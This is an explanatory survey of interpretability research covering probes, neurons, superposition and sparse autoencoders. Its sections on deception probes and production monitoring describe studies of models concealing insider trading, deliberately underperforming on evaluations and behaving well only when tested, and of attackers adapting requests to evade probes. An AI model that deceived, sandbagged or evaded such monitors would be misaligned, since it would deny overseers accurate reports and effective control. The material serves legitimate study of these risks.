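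A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the board to choose its moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a smaller version of the network, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time without using the board, even though the board was as readable in it as in the first layer of larger networks. A version with four layers did use the board to choose its moves.

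Even the full-sized network does not always need its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it had the whole board right. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to combine two methods.

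### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched for more abstract ideas, such as king safety, in a network trained without human games. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with handwritten evaluation rules, and programmed another 116 themselves. They fitted linear probes to the 16,384 activations at each of AlphaZero's 20 layers, at many points in a million-step training run. A penalty on the weights made each probe rely on a small number of activations.

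The probes predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position very badly early in training. They began to improve substantially after step 16,000, and from step 64,000 they reached an R² above 0.75 at the tenth layer. Many other concepts became easier to read from around step 32,000, about when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run gave similar results. Whether the opponent threatened checkmate became easier to read from layer to layer, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before AlphaZero's separate search procedure begins. Other concepts, including Stockfish's measure of threats, were easiest to read in early layers, as one would expect if the network used them as intermediate results and then discarded them.

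The probe's largest errors in predicting the Stockfish score included 12 positions that it rated as much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation rules can ignore such captures because its search deals with them, but AlphaZero's network has to take them into account itself.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may have found something that merely accompanies a concept, and they do not claim that AlphaZero uses the concepts they found. Editing one chess concept at a time is harder than flipping a disc in Othello, because changing one concept can change others. If a queen is pinned in front of its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. In later work, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and had four leading grandmasters study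 them.

### What the probe learns by itself

McGrath and colleagues point out that no layer of AlphaZero can hold information about a chess position that was not already in the input. Layers differ in how easily a simple classifier can extract that information. A flexible enough probe could compute a property itself from any activations that preserve the input, including those of an untrained network. The researchers therefore also trained probes on the raw input and on random target values. Probes on the raw input could read the number of pieces on the board, so finding that number in the activations is not evidence that the network learned it.

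Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018, using a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a tag at random and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always have tag 7 and "ran" tag 31. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

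selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

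Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must be due to the probe alone. Activations that identify words clearly make random tags easier to memorise, so low selectivity can reflect the activations as well as the probe. The choice of control also matters. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe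 could do well by detecting where an activation came from. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

### Places and dates

A probe can also get its answers from its training labels in a less obvious way. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2-70b and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. These probes reached an R² of 0.91, and probes with a hidden layer did only slightly better, at 0.93. Linear probes reached 0.84 for the year in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

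Suppose, however, that the model had only a separate direction for each country. The probe could then multiply each direction by that country's latitude and add up the results:

predicted latitude = Σ (latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0)

A probe could produce a reasonable map of the world by putting every place at the centre of its country. The activations would need to contain only the country each place is in, because the probe could learn where the countries are from its labels.

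To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without any places from one country, then used it to locate the places they had left out. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing would give 0.5. The average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right coordinates, which the researchers call weak evidence that the model represents geography itself. The evidence for time is stronger, since leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has since used the same data to look for curved representations of time and space in a smaller Llama 2 model, where a straight direction may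 be too simple a description.

### From presence to use

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a language model uses the directions that truth probes find. They gave models from the LLaMA-2 family a prompt with several statements, each followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE", and a final statement for the model to label. They then added the probe's direction θ to the activations for a false final statement, scaled so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect is

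(D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true statements.

The researchers found their directions from statements about cities and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. In the model with 13 billion weights, the direction from logistic regression had an effect of 0.13 and the difference of averages 0.77, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the model with 70 billion weights, the effects were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.58. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses its direction.

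An effect on the output does not establish what a direction represents, either. As a control, Marks and Tegmark took the difference between the average activations for texts with likely final words and for texts with unlikely ones, none of which stated facts. This direction was poor at recognising truth, but adding it in the smaller model still had an effect of 0.70, perhaps because the true Spanish statements were almost always the more likely ones. The intervention shows that the model's answer depends on the direction, but determining whether it represents truth or likelihood requires tests in which true statements are not usually the more likely ones, such as tests with negated statements.

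Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced how a probe's score arises inside the network. They replaced each block of neurons with an approximation that uses many features, few of which are active at once. Each active feature adds a known vector to the residual stream, so researchers can follow its contribution to the score θ·h or to the logit of the next token. For each prompt, they mapped the features that contributed to the score and to the logit, then removed those that mattered for only one of the two.

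In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity probe's score lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time but barely affected the probe's score, which averaged 101.8. A model's activations can therefore encode that a quotation is abusive through features that don't change its most likely next token. Those features might still affect later tokens, which this experiment did not measure.

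Truth was harder to separate. Removing the features specific to the truth probe lowered its score only from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed a quarter of the next tokens. Most of the score depended on features that the two maps shared. In the even smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the same removal barely changed the score. One of the most informative features for truth in Gemma responded strongly to the names of cities and countries, so the probe may have relied partly on the kinds of statement in its training data.

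### Can a probe detect deception?

A model can state a falsehood because it is mistaken, because someone asked for fiction, or because it intends to mislead. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to mislead rather than the falsehood itself. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. The researchers tell the model to act as either an honest or a deceptive person, and follow either instruction with the same factual statement. They train a linear probe to identify which instruction the model received, using the activations during the statement. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement is true.

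This probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. It also flagged some honest answers, and later work found that such probes often react to fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe for Gemma 2 9B and tried it on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, where it averaged 0.69. It scored 0.98 on a test where the model had been explicitly told to lie, but 0.37, worse than guessing, on one where the model was pressured to deny facts it knew. The wording of the two instructions accounted for about 71% of the differences between probes, far more than the layer or the training facts. Choosing the best instruction for each kind of deception raised the average to 0.80, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results.

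Probes trained on examples from each test reached at least 0.99 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate these examples. However, a probe trained on one kind of deception may not recognise another, and one trained on the test examples may pick up quirks of the collection process. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data, but one trained on an unusual form of lying fell to about 0.28 on five other types of truth.

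Deception detectors are also hard to test because the correct answers are uncertain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Even if a detector scores well on staged lies, its error rate on real ones is therefore unknown.

### Probes on production models

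Companies already use probes for the narrower purpose of detecting dangerous requests. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind now runs on public versions of Gemini. They studied requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble ordinary questions about computer security.

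False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined their probe with a language model that reads the request's text. The system uses the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between, about 8% of requests, to the language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margin of error was wide. The probe alone was more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language model.

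The probes did especially poorly on long inputs. A standard linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a few harmful lines in a long document barely affect the result. Using the highest scores instead of the average worked better and avoided the need to train on long documents, which would have cost over ten times as much. But none of these changes significantly reduced the success of attackers who kept adapting their requests to get past the probe.

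A probe can also stop working when the company updates the model it monitors. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) shows that the usual accuracy measures can miss this. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful requests still rank above harmless ones, so AUROC stays the same, but many harmless requests now score above the fixed alarm threshold. Checking the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates, whereas checking the ranking missed most of them. Probes are also harder to run on commercial servers, which process parts of many requests at once. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software that assigns each activation to the right request and lets a probe stop an answer midway.

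Developers also read activations when they assess a new model. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview and reported it in the model's system card, an account of its abilities and risks published in April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, a set of online notes on the card, an automated system sampled transcripts during training and measured features associated with deception, distress and awareness of being tested. A sparse autoencoder, which finds directions without labelled examples, supplied these features. The system selected transcripts in which a feature was in the top 1% of its range, then grouped and filtered them for worrying behaviour. Such a threshold will flag some transcripts even if the model is harmless, so the flags help choose which transcripts to examine.

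A model that is aware of being tested may behave well only during tests. What the model writes is an unreliable measure of this awareness. The notes on *Evaluation Awareness* in the same card report that Mythos Preview mentioned being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, explains that Anthropic also looked for awareness that the model had not put into words, and studied the effect of suppressing the corresponding activations.

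Some researchers also want to use probe scores as a training signal. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists this among its plans, but leaves open whether probes would still work on models that try to evade them. Training a model to lower a probe's score could stop the harmful behaviour or merely change the activations so that the probe no longer detects it.

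## Do single neurons have readable meanings?

A probe can find only the property that researchers trained it to recognise. Researchers who don't want to choose a property in advance can study the network's neurons and find out what each one responds to. Neurons are a natural place to look because the nonlinearity σ acts on each of them separately. The architecture doesn't single out the individual numbers in the residual stream in this way, so someone could rotate every vector in the stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model with different numbers but identical outputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore usually reserves the word "neuron" for directions that the architecture singles out, for example by applying a nonlinearity to them.

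### How to study a neuron

The quickest method is to run the network on a large collection of inputs and look at those that activate the neuron most. If the top 100 photographs all show dogs with floppy ears, the neuron may detect floppy ears, but it may also detect brown fur or the grass behind the dogs. To narrow this down, researchers can generate an image for the neuron. They start with random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the activation a:

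x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image and η is a small number that sets the size of each step. Saliency maps compute the same kind of derivative, but only once. Without further constraints, the process tends to produce a fine-grained pattern that excites the neuron but means nothing to people, so researchers penalise such patterns or shift the image slightly between steps. Text is harder because a token cannot change by a small amount, but researchers can have another model write passages meant to excite a language model's neuron.

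Both methods describe what activates a neuron. Its incoming weights show which earlier parts excite or inhibit it. In a language model, researchers can also find which tokens the neuron makes more likely by comparing the vector v that it adds to the residual stream with the final matrix's vector for each token. They can then ablate the neuron to test whether the outputs change as expected.

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI applied these methods to a group of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that each respond to curves in a particular orientation. The images they generated for these neurons showed curves. When they rotated artificial curves, the activation of one neuron fell as that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. Each neuron had positive weights from earlier detectors of lines and curves along its preferred arc, and negative weights from detectors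 at conflicting angles. The researchers then set weights by hand to match this description, and the resulting neurons responded to curves much as the originals did.

OpenAI's researchers found more abstract neurons in CLIP, a 2021 model trained to match images with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and pictures of the word "spider". CLIP also treated written words as evidence of objects, so it classified an apple as an iPod when the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple.

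### Cat faces and car fronts

Other neurons were harder to interpret. One in a later layer of InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic because they seem to have several unrelated meanings. We can't tell from a strong activation alone whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and ablating the neuron may affect how the network handles both.

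*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why training might produce such neurons. If each of a network's 1,000 neurons represented one concept, the network could represent at most 1,000 concepts. It could recognise far fewer whole objects, since recognising a dog also takes concepts for parts such as its face. The network would do better if it could spread more concepts over the same neurons. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show how it works.

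### Five features in a plane

This network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, and the bias b is a constant learned for each feature. In the training data, each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

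Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features and only two dimensions. When most features were present most of the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When features were rare, it could store all five, in directions 72 degrees apart around a circle.

Suppose that only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, and that every direction has length 1. To restore a feature, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

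- feature 1: cos 0° = 1
- features 2 and 5: cos 72° ≈ 0.31
- features 3 and 4: cos 144° ≈ −0.81

Features 2 and 5 are absent but seem to be present with a strength of 0.31, which is called interference. A bias of −0.31 lowers the three values to 0.69, 0 and −1.12, and ReLU turns the negative one into 0, so only feature 1 remains. The network can restore feature 1's full strength by making the directions longer. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a value of 1 comes out as 1, but a value of 0.5 comes out as about 0.28. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more than the two most important features.

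The scheme fails when certain features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present with a value of 1, each lowers the other to 0.19, while their interference with feature 2, which lies between them, adds up to 0.62. After a bias of −0.31 and the ReLU, the output includes feature 2, which was absent from the input, and omits features 1 and 3, which were present. Such errors matter little if features are rare. If each feature occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 0.1% of inputs contain two or more. If each occurs in half of inputs, 81% do.

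A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so the interference between any two can be much smaller than 0.31. The toy network shows that superposition can happen, but it doesn't show that superposition explains the cat-and-car neuron. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results would apply to real networks.

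### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, while superposition is one possible explanation for it. In the toy network, the first number in h rises with features 1, 2 and 5 and falls with features 3 and 4, so a neuron that computed this number would look polysemantic. A neuron can also look polysemantic for other reasons. For example, a network could multiply two numbers x and y by using the identity

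xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4,

with some neurons helping to compute the square of x + y and others the square of x − y. A researcher testing a neuron from the first group would find that it responds to x and also to y, even if the two have nothing to do with each other. Yet the network has only two quantities to represent and two dimensions to do it in. Or a neuron may respond to a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. Conversely, superposition can occur in the residual stream, where there are no neurons to be polysemantic.

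If a network stores more features than it has neurons, researchers need a larger set of directions to separate those features, which sparse autoencoders are meant to supply. If it doesn't, they may only need a better account of what the neurons do.

### The low scores of 2023

Two results from 2023 suggested that single neurons were a poor place to start explaining a network. At OpenAI, Cammarata and others gave GPT-4 excerpts of text with a GPT-2 neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real values. Of about 307,000 neurons, only 5,203, or about 1.7%, had an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in activation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata gives 1.7% as the share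 that was interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

Automated explanations improved after that. A later system described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in a sample its descriptions scored 0.61, slightly better than the 0.55 for descriptions written by people. But by then much of the field had turned to sparse autoencoders.

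### Rereading the evidence

Cammarata, by then at the startup Goodfire, published the essay in October 2026. He argues that researchers, himself included, gave up on neurons because they had misread the evidence. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both. If he is right, a plain V should excite the neuron, and a cat or car without one should not.

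Cammarata also rejects his own reading of the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, he and Olah found that a car feature seemed to feed into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, much as the toy network recovers feature 1 from h. He now writes that no later neuron reads this combination. He knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

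In his main experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He kept the model's size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he found that 99% to 100% of those in the new last layer were. He blames the original result on problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools for studying the network.

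Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a network with fewer neurons should put more unrelated features on each one. He found instead that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as all cars, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car. The smaller networks provide better evidence against superposition than the full-sized one, whose last layer has 1,024 channels for 1,000 categories, enough for each category to have its own. The results are weaker evidence about language models, which may have to represent far more people, places and facts than they have neurons.

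For language models, Cammarata relies on what he calls preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Neurons in recent language models usually compute a product of two numbers, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron adds the vector v to the residual stream when its activation is positive and −v when it is negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

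These estimates depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. One neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic, but more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated because the analysis looked only at earlier text and missed that the next word was "boat". Cammarata asks readers to treat the percentages as rough estimates. The OpenAI study scored predictions of activations in GPT-2, while the new audit counts jobs in a different model, so the results don't show that neurons became some fifty times more readable between 2023 and 2026.

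### How a neuron could collect its meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

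In superposition, a network combines features because they rarely interfere with each other, so researchers can learn almost nothing from which ones share a neuron. But in recursive generalization, each new meaning grows out of an old one, so the combination reflects what the network has learned. However, with enough steps, people can invent a connection between almost any two concepts. To rule this out, researchers need to save copies of the network during training and check that the intermediate meaning appeared before the final one. Cammarata writes that he has now watched neurons grow in this way, and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

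### The replies

The essay drew some enthusiastic reactions, but *Media Monitor* also reports criticism from three researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

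Hilton's estimate is consistent with the 90%, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how a model works. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, which form about 100 billion pairs. Even a perfect list of labels would not show which neurons affect each other, or how their combined effects produce an answer.

### Testing neurons in language models

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested some of these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and ablated the rest, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2 before, this would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

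They also grouped each neuron's activations by which parts of the network caused them and which parts used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second group for "tornado". They concluded that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. One neuron responds to the percent sign in "the 1%", but only in discussions of wealth inequality. Given only the descriptions, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the test used random text for comparison. A passage about the richest 1% is easy to tell from a recipe, but would be harder to tell from a passage about 1% interest rates. The researchers also ablated neurons and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions.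 This undid 73% of the ablation damage that replacing strong activations could undo. This result is more informative than the 95% accuracy because it measures whether a description is precise enough to substitute for the neuron.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studies what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, although it seems polysemantic if judged only by these inputs. An automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read the vectors that neurons add, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.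 The lens describes vectors in terms of words, so it could miss a concept that no word expresses.

They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to activations steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

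These results fit earlier work by Arora, Wu and colleagues. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), they found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and they used this to trace circuits made of neurons.

The results look less favourable for larger models, which need more neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 models from several families, measuring how many neurons each model needs per token if the loss may rise by only 2.9%. Across Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The number needed also rose in the other three families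 of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, a block that processes every token and that the test had not touched. Counting it raises the share that the test kept to about 18%. The study did not test whether the neurons are readable, so its title claims more than it shows. But explaining one prediction through hundreds of thousands of neurons would be a huge task even if every neuron had a clear label.

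### What would settle the dispute

An audit of neurons also needs controls. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

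A fair test of the 90% claim would therefore mix neurons from a trained model with random directions and neurons from an untrained model, without telling the raters which is which. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in part of their study, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the claim. Applying the 2023 scoring method to a current model, and the new audit to GPT-2, would also show how much of the change comes from the models and how much from the way they are measured.

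The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the original reasons for studying a network's internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unforeseen situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts where people most need it.

Even if most neurons had readable meanings, the network could still store other features across groups of them. To show that it does, researchers would have to find a feature spread over neurons with unrelated meanings, identify later neurons that recover the feature from that combination, and change the network's output by editing the combination. If careful searches of large language models kept failing to find such cases, Cammarata's account would be much more convincing.

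## Can activations be split into parts with one meaning each?

If a network spreads its features over groups of neurons, researchers need to find the directions that represent those features without knowing the features in advance. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network trained on the activations of the first. It learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction has a single meaning.

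### How a sparse autoencoder works

The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained has two layers. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each feature i:

f_i = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i)

Here e_i is a list of weights and b_i is a constant. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction d_i by its number and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c:

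x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Training adjusts all these weights and constants to minimise, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the direction, training could bring the penalty close to zero by making every f_i tiny and every direction correspondingly long.

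Suppose each activation has three numbers and the autoencoder has learned four directions of length 1: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3, 4, 6) is the sum of 3 times the first direction, 4 times the second and 6 times the third. It is also 6 times the third plus 5 times the fourth. Both sums are exact, but the penalty is 13λ for the first and 11λ for the second, so training favours the second, which uses only two features. If the encoder's weights equal the directions, its four products with the activation are 3, 4, 6 and 5. Setting b to −4 for the first two features and 0 for the others leaves 0, 0, 6 and 5 after the ReLU.

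The penalty also makes the active features too weak. If a feature has strength a and is at right angles to the other active ones, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest when the autoencoder gives it strength f = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, the 6 and the 5 would shrink to 5.5 and 4.5. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps only the k largest values from the encoder and sets the rest to 0. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies it to a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, with reconstruction error as the only loss. With k = 2, TopK would keep the 6 and the 5 in the example. But researchers have to choose k, and with k = 1 the autoencoder could reconstruct (3, 4, 6) only by learning a single direction that mixes the two features.

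### From 512 neurons to millions of features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from this layer, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely. Some of its features responded to very specific kinds of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

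They had first tried to train a language model with readable neurons by allowing only a few to be active at once. The neurons were still polysemantic, perhaps because a neuron with two meanings can predict better than a neuron with one. Suppose an on-or-off neuron has to help predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different correct token. If the neuron turns on in only one of them, the model is certain there but has to guess among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it turns on in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. An autoencoder is trained with a different loss, the squared error, which doesn't necessarily favor such mixtures.

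Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 65% of the largest autoencoder's features never became active, which leaves roughly 12 million working features. In the smallest autoencoder, 2% never became active.

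One feature is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text, the feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, and it is the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. To test its effect, they fixed its value at 10 times the highest they had observed. The software replaces f_i with the chosen value α, decodes the result and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so the activation becomes

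x + (α − f_i) d_i

This is ordinary steering with a direction from the autoencoder. Claude began to describe itself as the bridge, and Anthropic let the public talk to this altered version, *Golden Gate Claude*. But 10 times the maximum is far outside normal use, so the test is better evidence of what the direction can make the model do than of what the feature does in an ordinary conversation.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives more detailed evidence from a feature for errors in code. The feature was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and on function calls with invalid input. Turning it up made Claude invent an error message for correct code. When the researchers set it to a large negative value on code with the misspelling, Claude gave the output the program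 would have produced without the mistake.

OpenAI trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on a layer of GPT-4 in 2024. Other companies have published autoencoders for models that anyone can download. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, also from 2024, covers the layers of small Gemma 2 models, and training it took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The startup Goodfire released autoencoders for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in January 2025. That December, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 family, whose largest model has 27 billion weights.

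### Naming the features and scoring the names

No one can name millions of features by hand, so a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. Researchers then test whether the description predicts the feature's activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three such tests. The first is simulation, the method OpenAI had used on GPT-2's neurons. Detection takes less compute because a language model only has to identify which passages contain tokens that activate the feature. In fuzzing, researchers mark tokens in each passage, correctly in some and incorrectly in others, and the model has to identify the correct markings.

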